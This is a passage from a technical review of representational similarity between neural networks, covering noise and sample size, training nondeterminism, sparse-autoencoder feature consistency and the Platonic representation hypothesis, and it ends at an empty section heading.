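In most of the retraining experiments, every copy was trained on the same data with a different seed. But data contain errors, and two networks trained on separately collected data have different errors to fit. Ali Hussaini Umar and Alessandro Laio studied this case in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. They derived an exact formula for how closely the representations of two such networks agree when the networks are simple, then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers.

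### Following each input's nearest neighbour

Umar and Laio treat two representations as similar if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. For each test input, they find its nearest neighbour in network A's representation. They then rank the other inputs by distance from that test input in network B's representation and record the neighbour's rank. The rank is always 1 if the two networks arrange the inputs identically, and every rank is equally likely if the arrangements are unrelated.

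The score measures how far the recorded ranks are from equally likely. The researchers sort the ranks into $M$ equal bins and compute

$$\log M + \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ranks in bin $i$. With four bins, an even spread gives a score of 0. If 70% of the neighbours fall in the closest bin and 10% in each of the others, the score is 0.45, and if all of them fall in the closest bin it reaches its maximum of 1.39.

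Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation changes neither this score nor linear CKA. Umar and Laio preferred their score because CKA captures only linear correspondences, and real representations can be curved. The score can also differ depending on which of two representations, A or B, is used to predict the other. If A's neighbours predict B's better than B's predict A's, Umar and Laio call A the more informative representation.

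### A formula for linear networks

In the simplest experiment, each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the target is a fixed weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the variance of the weighted sum divided by the variance of the noise, so at an SNR of 1 half of the variation in the targets is noise. Two networks with two linear layers each learn from their own $n$ samples, with separate inputs and separate noise. With $a = n/d$ for the number of samples per input dimension, the correlation between the networks' hidden activity after training is

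$$\rho = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + \frac{1}{a-1}}, & a > 1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + \frac{1}{1-a}}, & a < 1.\end{cases}$$

At an SNR of 1, the formula gives a correlation of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ with two samples per dimension, $1/(1+\tfrac14) = 0.8$ with five, and $1/(1+100)$, or almost 0, with 1.01. The table applies the formula to inputs with 200 dimensions.

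| Training samples | Samples per dimension | Correlation at SNR 1 | Correlation at SNR 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 202 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 220 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Cleaner data always bring the two networks closer together, but more data do not. Going from 100 samples to 202 almost destroys the agreement.

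For a correlation of $\rho$, the neighbour score is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2) - \tfrac12\rho^2$, which is only 0.02 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.19 at $\rho = 0.8$. Linear CKA would equal $\rho^2$ in this setting, or 0.25 and 0.64 at the same correlations. Representations can therefore be moderately similar by CKA even when their neighbours are almost unpredictable.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. One is that the inputs in both training sets have the same principal directions, which is never exactly true of two finite random samples. The other is that the first layer ends in a particularly simple form, which earlier research found in deep linear networks trained from small weights. The formula also describes fully trained networks in the limit of many samples and many dimensions. Umar and Laio tested it in simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, repeated 50 times, and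 the results matched the predicted curves.

The simple form of the first layer limits what the theorem can show about representations. Each of the 100 hidden units computes the same number multiplied by its own constant, and the output is proportional to that number too. The hidden activity of two such networks is therefore exactly as similar as their outputs. The formula shows how noise in the data makes separately trained networks differ, but it can't describe representations that differ when the outputs match, as those of Braun and colleagues do.

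### Why agreement collapses at the interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a network can just fit its training data exactly. For the linear networks, this occurs at one sample per dimension. Their output is a single weighted sum of the inputs, no matter how many hidden units they have, so with 200 dimensions the sum has only 200 weights to adjust.

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, just enough to fit two points exactly. If the points are close together horizontally, a small error in the height of either one tilts the line a lot, so a second pair with different errors can give a very different line. When the line is fitted to 20 points, most of the errors cancel.

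Similarly, along each principal direction of the training inputs, the network learns the true weight plus an error whose variance is the noise variance divided by $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. In large samples, the smallest $\lambda$ is about $(1-\sqrt a)^2$, where $a$ is the number of samples per dimension. This is 1.5 at five samples per dimension, 0.17 at two, and 0.002 at 1.1. With 1.1 samples per dimension, the error in the direction where the inputs vary least therefore has about 420 times the variance of the noise. Because the two networks have independent noise, their errors in this direction are unrelated, and they are much larger than the true weights the networks share.

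With fewer samples than dimensions, the training inputs don't vary in some directions. Training from small starting weights leaves the weights for those directions near zero, and the inputs vary enough in the remaining directions to keep the errors moderate again. But the two training sets now cover different directions, which is why the formula has the extra factor $a$. With half as many samples as dimensions, the correlation can't exceed 0.5 even without noise.

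Test error also peaks at the threshold and falls on either side of it, a pattern known as double descent.

### Lower test error with less agreement

However, higher agreement doesn't always come with lower test error. Umar and Laio report that with more than one sample per dimension, linear networks trained at different signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) have the same test error but agree to different degrees. With very few samples, the networks trained at a high SNR agree more than the others but also have a higher test error.

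Both results depend on how one measures the error. Above the threshold, the expected squared error equals the noise variance times $a/(a-1)$, regardless of signal strength. With a noise variance of 1 and two samples per dimension, the error is 2 at SNRs of both 1 and 5, while the correlation between networks rises from 0.50 to 0.83. But a stronger signal also makes the targets vary more. As a share of the targets' variance, the error is 100% at the lower SNR and 33% at the higher one, so the group whose networks agree more also predicts better. Dividing by the targets' variance also reverses the ranking when there are very few samples. At 0.1 samples per dimension, the error is 2.0 at the lower SNR and 5.6 at the higher one, or 101% and 94% of the targets' variance.

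Under the formulas, networks with better test performance can agree less with each other. The effect is small, but no rescaling removes it. With an SNR of 5 and 200 dimensions, going from 110 to 130 samples raises the test error from 4.47 to 4.61, because the network is approaching the threshold. It also raises the correlation between networks from 0.38 to 0.41, because their training sets have more directions in common.

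### ReLU networks and wrong labels

Umar and Laio repeated the experiment with 20 ReLU units in the hidden layer, a case for which nobody has an exact formula. This network has about 4,000 weights, and agreement was lowest near 4,000 samples. Unlike in the linear case, agreement did not fall to zero there, and it stayed higher when the data were cleaner.

Umar and Laio also trained a linear and a ReLU network on the same data. The target was a linear function of the input, so the linear network had, as expected, the lower test error except near its own threshold. But neighbours in the ReLU network predicted neighbours in the linear one better than the reverse. They conclude that a network can perform better and still learn a less informative representation, and they attribute the difference to ReLU networks being able to express a wider range of functions.

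"Informative" here means informative about how the other network arranges the inputs, not directly about the task. If the linear network's hidden layer reduces each input to roughly one number, as in the theorem, it keeps enough for this task but discards most of the input, so it can hardly predict distances in a layer that kept more. The extra information in the ReLU network resembles the attributes that Sevetlidis appended to his classifiers.

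In their label-noise experiment, Umar and Laio trained each convolutional network on between 100 and 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Agreement in the layer before the output was higher with fewer wrong labels and lowest near the interpolation threshold. Test error peaked there even without added noise, possibly because the dataset's own labels contain mistakes. A simpler network trained on MNIST behaved similarly.

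Those pairs shared their starting weights but were trained on different data. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025) instead gave ten networks the same images with the same wrong labels, and changed only the starting weights. Their score is the average rank of the neighbours, scaled so that 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means none. They varied the width of the networks rather than the amount of data, and again found the poorest agreement around the threshold.

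In the widest networks, an input's neighbours in one network's hidden representation almost perfectly predicted its neighbours in another's, however many labels were wrong. The ten output scores that determine each network's answer agreed closely only when the labels were clean. Networks can therefore arrange inputs in nearly the same way in their hidden layers and still produce different outputs, because each network's last layer fits the wrong labels differently. Test error stayed high in the runs with wrong labels, so consistent representations did not imply accurate answers.

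Some of this consistency may have little to do with training. Umar and colleagues also compared very wide trained networks with layers of random, untrained weights, and found that each predicted the other's neighbours well. A wide random layer largely preserves the distances between the original images, and two networks that both preserve these distances will be consistent with each other. The labels had more influence in narrow networks. Hidden representations learned from partly wrong labels were more informative than those learned from correct labels, and on MNIST the test error was also lower. When all the labels were random, the representations were less informative than those from random weights.

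### One-bit changes and rounding errors

Training also introduces noise. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) isolated several sources of this noise by varying one at a time and fixing the others. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of about 90%.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Prediction disagreement |
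|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics software | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. This had almost the same effect as drawing new starting weights. In one pair, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both networks finished near 90%. Two networks with 10% error can disagree on at most 20% of answers, and runs that began one bit apart disagreed on about half that many.

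The one-bit change altered no predictions in networks without a hidden layer, because gradient descent leads all of them to the same best solution. Its effect was also weaker on the easier MNIST task, where it led to 0.30% disagreement and all the ordinary sources of noise together led to 0.56%.

These figures all concern outputs. To compare representations, Summers and Dinneen calculated linear CKA at six layers for pairs of networks, using 25 networks for each ordinary source of randomness. The sources again had similar effects, and CKA varied much more between layers than between sources.

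Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) later measured how very small weight changes affect hidden activity in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network at some point in training, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both versions with the same random choices. They then compared the two networks' last block of layers before the output using linear CKA, converted to an angle where 0 means identical representations. The angle was larger when the change was larger or came earlier. The researchers also failed to find a reordering of the units that would bring the two sets of weights together, so the two networks had probably not learned the same units in a different order.

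Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the two networks diverge, but the same small changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen had found that accuracy varied nearly as much between runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes as between runs that differed from the start. The results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and removed all noise after it.

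Wider, shallower networks were less sensitive, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Weight decay made the networks more sensitive. This is some evidence against the hope that weight decay leads every run to the same representation, as it would in a two-layer linear network. But Kwok and colleagues compared these settings by how much the training error rises on a straight path between the two networks' weights, and the representations could be similar even if the error rises sharply.

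Choosing a seed controls every source of noise in the table except rounding errors. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared rounding errors with all the random choices a seed controls, across several kinds of graphics processor. For a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, rounding alone led to 14.68% disagreement between runs, and the seeded choices alone led to 14.89%. Accuracy varied by no more than 0.1 points in either case, though on other datasets it varied far more within single categories and small groups of people.

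Zhuang and colleagues trained small networks on a processor designed to give repeatable results. They put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in one batch, so that the order of the images should not matter mathematically. Changing the order still changed some predictions, because the processor added the same numbers in a different sequence. On ordinary graphics processors, forcing a fixed sequence multiplied computing time by between 1.01 and about 7.5, depending on the processor and the network.

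Zhuang and colleagues measured outputs and the distance between the trained weights, but did not compare hidden activity. Distance between weights is a poor substitute because it depends on the arbitrary order of the units. Kwok and colleagues found direct evidence that such tiny disturbances affect the representation.

### Geometric stability within one network

Retraining a network to check whether it learns the same representation again takes a lot of compute. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a score that needs only one trained network. The score measures whether different parts of a layer arrange the inputs in the same way.

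To compute the score, Raju splits the layer's units into two random halves and calculates the distance between every pair of inputs twice, once from each half. He then takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances and averages it over 30 random splits. A score near 1 means either half of the units is enough to recover the arrangement of the inputs.

Suppose a 128-unit layer carries ten unrelated quantities. If every unit is a different mixture of all ten, any 64 units contain roughly the same information, and the score is high. A rotation of the layer can make ten units hold one quantity each and leave the other 118 inactive. A random split then divides the ten quantities between the halves, so the two sets of distances are only weakly related and the score is low. Linear CKA between the two versions is exactly 1, because they differ only by a rotation.

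CKA compares two representations and ignores how either one distributes its information among units, while Raju's score, geometric stability, depends on that distribution and is computed from a single network. In one test, he rewrote the representations of vision models using their 300 directions of largest variation as the new units. CKA between the new and original representations was 0.972, but geometric stability fell from 0.732 to −0.136. Raju notes that the score is useful when the individual units matter, for example when researchers plan to remove some of them or study only a sample, but has no advantage otherwise.

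Raju tested whether training could change one measure without the other. He trained 18-layer classifiers with sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights that keep error low even when they are disturbed. A radius sets the size of the disturbance. He compared each network with one trained normally, using 15 seeds per setting.

| Radius | CIFAR-10: CKA with normal training | CIFAR-10: geometric stability | CIFAR-100: CKA with normal training | CIFAR-100: geometric stability |
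|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 1.000 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | 0.949 | 0.831 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| 0.05 | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| 0.20 | 0.925 | 0.851 | 0.765 | 0.822 |

Test accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and between 77.0% and 78.1% on CIFAR-100, so networks with similar accuracy differed in both stability and CKA. The drop in CKA is harder to interpret than the change in stability because the first row compares each normally trained network with itself, which guarantees a score of 1. Any change to training, even of one bit, can produce a different network, and on CIFAR-100 nearly all of the drop occurs at the smallest radius. Comparing two normal runs that began one bit apart would show how much of the drop the method itself causes.

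Raju also scored 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families on geometric stability and on how useful their representations were estimated to be for new tasks. DINOv2, a family trained on images without labels, ranked near the top in estimated usefulness on three of six datasets, but last or next to last in stability on the same three. It ranked high on both measures on satellite images. Across the other 35 families, the two measures were only weakly related.

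The geometric stability score may help researchers who use probes. Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of each model's units and recorded how much their accuracy varied. Among models whose representations suited the task equally well, those with higher geometric stability had less variation in probe accuracy on five of the six datasets. How well the representation suited the task predicted this variation more reliably, and did so on all six datasets.

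Despite its name, geometric stability does not appear to measure stability under noise in the input. Raju tested the models on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 19 kinds of severe image corruption. On CIFAR-100, models with higher stability scores lost as much of their usefulness as the others, and on CIFAR-10 they lost slightly more.

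## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Raju's stability score is high when every unit carries a mixture of many quantities, but this mixing makes single units hard to interpret. A unit in a language model often responds in several unrelated contexts. To separate these responses, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Each feature is a direction in the representation that ideally stands for one property of the text, such as the presence of a percent sign.

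Some researchers hope to list every feature of a model with sparse autoencoders and then check safety properties, for example that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this assumes a network has one correct list of features and that an autoencoder can find it. If both assumptions hold, autoencoders trained on the same network from different seeds should find the same features. Autoencoders trained on two different networks may still disagree, because the networks themselves may differ.

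### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

The researcher runs a large amount of text through a finished language model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activity at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word). If $r$ is the activity for one token, a common type of autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(Er + b), \qquad \hat r = Df + b'.$$

The encoder ($E$ and $b$) gives every feature a strength. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder ($D$ and $b'$) multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a column of $D$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error, $\lVert r - \hat r\rVert^2$. It needs no labels because the target is the input.

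An autoencoder for a layer with 768 values may have 32,768 features, so without a limit on active features it could copy its input. The older, standard type uses ReLU instead of TopK and adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the feature strengths, that pushes most of the strengths to zero.

Like accuracy for a classifier, reconstruction error evaluates only the output $\hat r$, not the features that produced it. Suppose that words starting with L add the direction (1, 0) to a layer's activity, and that the word "lion" also adds (0, 1). The activity is then (1, 0) for "lamp" and (1, 1) for "lion". One autoencoder might learn the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (1, 0) and (1, 1). If two features can be active at once, both autoencoders reconstruct both words exactly. But the first autoencoder's "starts with L" feature is active for "lion", while the second's is inactive because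 its "lion" feature already includes the (1, 0) direction.

Researchers call this feature absorption. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, notes in a write-up that when different absorptions lead to similar errors, autoencoders can learn entirely different features. A stricter limit on the number of active features can settle the choice between the two autoencoders. If the limit is one, the first autoencoder can't reconstruct "lion" exactly, but the second can.

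### Two autoencoders trained on one network

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. The autoencoders were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Features, like units, are numbered arbitrarily, so the researchers paired the features of two autoencoders one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

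Two autoencoders shared 42% of their features by this rule. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. The cutoff of 0.7 is a choice, but the cosines formed two groups, close matches and weak ones. Letting several features have the same partner hardly changed the 42%, so the one-to-one rule doesn't explain the low figure.

Training more autoencoders only slowly increased the share of features with counterparts. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. The trend suggested that some features would never have one, however many seeds the researchers added.

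Some unmatched features were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from examples, then tested how well the description predicted which passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. Shared features scored higher on average, but one unmatched feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a description that scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

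The overlap depended on how the researchers built and trained the autoencoders:

| Change | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|
| More features in the list | Lower |
| More features active at once | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK | Higher |

The last row comes from GPT-2, and the difference remained when the researchers compared autoencoders with similar numbers of active features. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Earlier research had found more absorption with fewer active features and with longer training, but both changes made the autoencoders agree more.

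Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier studies of GPT-2 in which more than 90% of features matched across seeds. These figures are compatible with 30% because those autoencoders had fewer features and used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and both choices raise the overlap. No single percentage therefore describes how consistent sparse autoencoders are in general. Size may matter because a small autoencoder has room only for common, prominent features, which most runs find, while a larger one also has to include rarer features, which can be chosen in more ways.

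Features can also match closely because of how the autoencoders were set up. Another group matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that every autoencoder in it started from the same random seed, which probably inflated the match.

### A score for feature consistency

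Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency as a standard criterion for autoencoders, alongside reconstruction error and the number of active features. Their paper appeared in revised form as *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). If two autoencoders have decoder directions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $a'_1, \dots, a'_n$, their score is

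$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\sigma(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 1 means that the two lists are the same except for the order, length and sign of the directions. In the "lion" example, the first features match perfectly and the second have a cosine of 0.71, so the score is 0.85.

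Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem from earlier research on sparse representations. The theorem gives conditions under which any two autoencoders must learn the same features, up to order and scaling. Each input must use at most $k$ features, the reconstruction must be exact, and the data must be varied enough. The features must also satisfy the spark condition, which requires that two different combinations of at most $k$ features never add up to the same activity. The features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy this condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$, because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two.

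The requirement for varied data is the hardest to meet. For a list of $n$ features, the theorem relies on a suitable set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16 features and three active at once, this is 940,800. With 16,384 features and three active, it is about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$, whereas Song and colleagues trained autoencoders of this size on 500 million tokens. The number is sufficient but may not be necessary, so real autoencoders could still agree with far less data. The researchers accept that nobody can check this condition on a real language model, and treat a high score there as evidence of approximate consistency without a guarantee.

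One test of the idea used artificial data with known features. The data consisted of 50,000 examples, each a mixture of three of 16 random directions in eight dimensions. TopK autoencoders of the right size recovered the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard type. During training, the score between autoencoders trained from different seeds closely followed the score against the true features, so it would be a useful substitute when the true features are unknown.

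The two scores separated when the autoencoder was the wrong size:

| True features | Learned features | Match with true features | Match between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When a sparse autoencoder has too many learned features, several can fit one true feature almost equally well. Different runs settle on different ones, so two autoencoders can both be nearly right and still disagree. An autoencoder with too few learned features can't represent every true feature. Song and colleagues think autoencoders for language models have too few, because language contains a few common concepts and a very large number of rare ones. In their simulations, a group of features that was twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many learned features.

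### Consistency on a real language model

On Pythia-160M, the best consistency score was about 0.80, for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features. Rare features matched less well between seeds:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
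| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The most frequent features had counterparts in every other autoencoder and the rarest had none, but many unmatched features were more active than the ones all the autoencoders shared.

Song and colleagues also checked whether features with similar directions had similar meanings. They generated a description of each feature and had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions in each matched pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs with cosines below 0.12 averaged 1.71. Features with similar directions therefore usually have similar apparent meanings, at least as an automated system describes them.

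The score of 0.80 is an average that includes weak matches, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared. It also ignores the encoder, which Paulo and Belrose required to match too. Song and colleagues' autoencoders were half the size of those that shared 42% of their features, and they took their input from a different part of the network. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings and kept the most consistent ones for each type of autoencoder, so their result shows what careful tuning can achieve. An autoencoder tuned only for reconstruction may score lower.

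Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less consistent than those with an L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different language models and consistency scores, and only Song and colleagues tuned each type for consistency. They also found that many features in their standard autoencoders were rarely active and matched poorly, which lowered the average score. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which one reverses the ranking.

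### Whether there has to be one correct list

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a feature list is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but that researchers shouldn't expect it to be complete or universal. On this view, inconsistency between lists is not a serious failure. Both lists in the "lion" example describe the activity exactly, and either could help someone predict or change what the network does. Similarly, several maps can divide a city into different districts and all be accurate.

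Song and colleagues reply that even a practical description is more useful if its parts are stable. Researchers put a lot of effort into naming and studying features, and have to start again if the next autoencoder finds different ones. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but for claims about causes or safety, they want researchers to state how much stability is enough and then measure it.

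People disagree partly because they want to draw different conclusions. If strengthening a feature reliably changes a model's behaviour, that result holds whether or not a second autoencoder would have found the feature. But a claim that a model has no feature for deception depends on the list of features being complete. Paulo and Belrose found meaningful features in one autoencoder that had no match in another, which is direct evidence that a single autoencoder's list is incomplete.

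Consistency is also a poor guide to importance. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups or languages with little training text may be less consistent because they are rare, so researchers who keep only consistent features could overlook them. A consistent feature may also misrepresent what the network computes, since the same error could occur in every training run.

### Autoencoders trained on two networks

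Each of these comparisons kept the language model fixed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, instead compared autoencoders trained on nine copies of Pythia-70m that were each trained from a different random seed. The autoencoders read the model's residual stream, a running total of 512 values to which every layer adds.

McCann matched decoder directions between copies of a network and found average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.93. At the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a similarity above 0.5. By the usual measure, the networks had learned nearly the same features.

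He then used the autoencoder from one copy to reconstruct the activity of another, and scored the result by $R^2$, the fraction of variance explained. The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer. From the third layer on, every average was negative, which is worse than the score of 0 for always predicting the mean activity.

McCann's explanation is that the copies represent inputs in nearly the same arrangement but in different coordinates, so they are roughly equivalent up to rotation. An encoder that looks for a feature along (1, 0) will miss it in a network that stores it along (0, 1). To test this, he ran the same text through two copies, giving tables of activity $R$ and $R'$, and found the rotation or reflection that best aligned them:

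$$Q = \underset{O^{\mathsf T}O = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert R'O - R\rVert_F.$$

After McCann applied $Q$ to align the second copy's activity with the first's, the first copy's autoencoder explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. By this measure, the same correction also worked on a transformer with about 104,000 weights that he had trained to track nested brackets.

But good reconstruction doesn't show that the features mean the same thing. When McCann gave the bracket model's autoencoders random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activity, they explained 94% to 98% of the variance in the noise. An autoencoder can apparently reconstruct almost anything that varies mainly in the same directions as the real activity. Much of the recovery after rotation could come from lining up those directions, even if individual features respond to different text.

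McCann tested the features individually by correlating each one's strength in two copies of Pythia on the same text. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the copies were aligned by rotation, and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards. Squaring the correlations after alignment gives a shared variance of 6% to 19%, so most of the variation in when and how strongly features respond remains unexplained. McCann attributes this remaining variation to a smaller difference that no rotation can remove.

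He also claims that $Q$ looks like a rotation drawn completely at random. The distance between $Q$ and the identity matrix averaged 31.99, almost exactly the 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. But for any rotation this distance is

$$\lVert Q - I\rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Any rotation for which this sum is near zero gives the same result, including most reorderings of the units. McCann ruled out a simple reordering separately, and found that the eigenvalues of $Q$ also matched those of random rotations. In his summary, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), he names this as the claim he would most like others to check.

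The matching decoder directions are harder to explain. If two networks differ by a random rotation, their features' directions should differ by it too. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features in 512 dimensions. In that space, the best match for a random direction among 4,096 others has a cosine of only about 0.16. Cosines above 0.9 therefore suggest that something other than the networks aligned the decoders.

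The autoencoders may have started from the same weights, as those in Gemma Scope did, but McCann doesn't report whether they did. He collected only 65,536 tokens of activity from each copy for training and testing, so the decoders may also have stayed close to their starting weights. If so, the high cosines would reflect the shared starting weights and reveal little about Pythia. Training the autoencoders again from separate seeds would settle the question. The work is also a single preprint on small models, and McCann leaves tests on models with 10 billion or more weights to future work.

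### Separating the tool from the network

When two autoencoders trained on the same network find different features, the difference must come from the autoencoders, because both received identical activity. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to autoencoder training, which can end in many solutions that no small adjustment improves. The 30% overlap in features on Llama 3 8B is therefore no evidence that Llama would learn a different representation if retrained. At most, it suggests that the representation allows several sparse descriptions with similar errors.

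When autoencoders trained on two networks find different features, the cause could be the networks, their coordinates or the autoencoders. Aligning the networks corrects for differences in coordinates. To estimate how much the autoencoders contribute, a researcher needs at least two per network, trained from different seeds. If two autoencoders on one network share 42% of their features, and autoencoders on two aligned networks share 40%, the autoencoders could account for nearly all the difference. If the autoencoders on the aligned networks share only 10%, the networks probably differ as well.

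McCann's baseline was the same autoencoder applied to the network it was trained on. This shows how good a reconstruction to expect, but not how much a second autoencoder trained on that network would differ from the first. Researchers who only want to know whether two networks have similar representations can avoid this problem by comparing the networks' activity directly, for example with CKA.

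## Comparisons between independently built large models

Researchers can compare finished models from different developers instead of retraining a large model. These comparisons provide the strongest case that better performance leads models to similar representations. If capable models arrange inputs in the same way despite different architectures, data and objectives, the details of training may matter less than experiments on small retrained networks suggest.

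### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues argue that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, and a model that learns enough from either images or text should recover the structure behind both.

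Their main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the images, and a language model processed the captions. For every pair of layers, one from each model, the researchers calculated the share of ten nearest neighbours that the images and their captions had in common, and kept the highest score.

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and better vision models likewise shared more with language models. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that 1.6 neighbours out of ten were shared, compared with the 0.1 out of ten expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score falls short of perfect mostly because of noise or because the models really differ.

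"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on many of 19 classification tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker models varied more. But 49 of the 78 were small networks that were each trained on a different dataset, and many of these datasets contained synthetic images. If these small networks made up most of the weaker models, differences in their training data could explain much of the variation in their representations.

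Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks and data leaves fewer options.
- Larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen with size.

The argument depends heavily on the preference for simple solutions. Adding tasks rules out representations that lack useful information, but not variants that are stretched or carry extra information the heads don't use.

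Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized case. A contrastive model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and a suitable network, the dot product of its representations of $a$ and $b$ becomes, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of drawing that pair from observations close together in time. If $a$ and $b$ each make up 10% of observations and the pair has a probability of 5%, the value is $\log 5$, or 1.61. If they were unrelated, it would be 0. When every event has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and text. Models of either kind then learn the same distances between events, so their representations differ at most by a rotation and a shift.

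Real images and captions don't correspond one to one, since many captions fit the same photograph and, as Huh and colleagues note, no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggest that the amount of information images and text share limits how closely models of them can agree. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a similar result for joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict one part of an input's representation from another. The solutions for images and text match up to a rotation if both depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. The theorem does not establish how closely real data meet these conditions.

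### Models of molecules and materials

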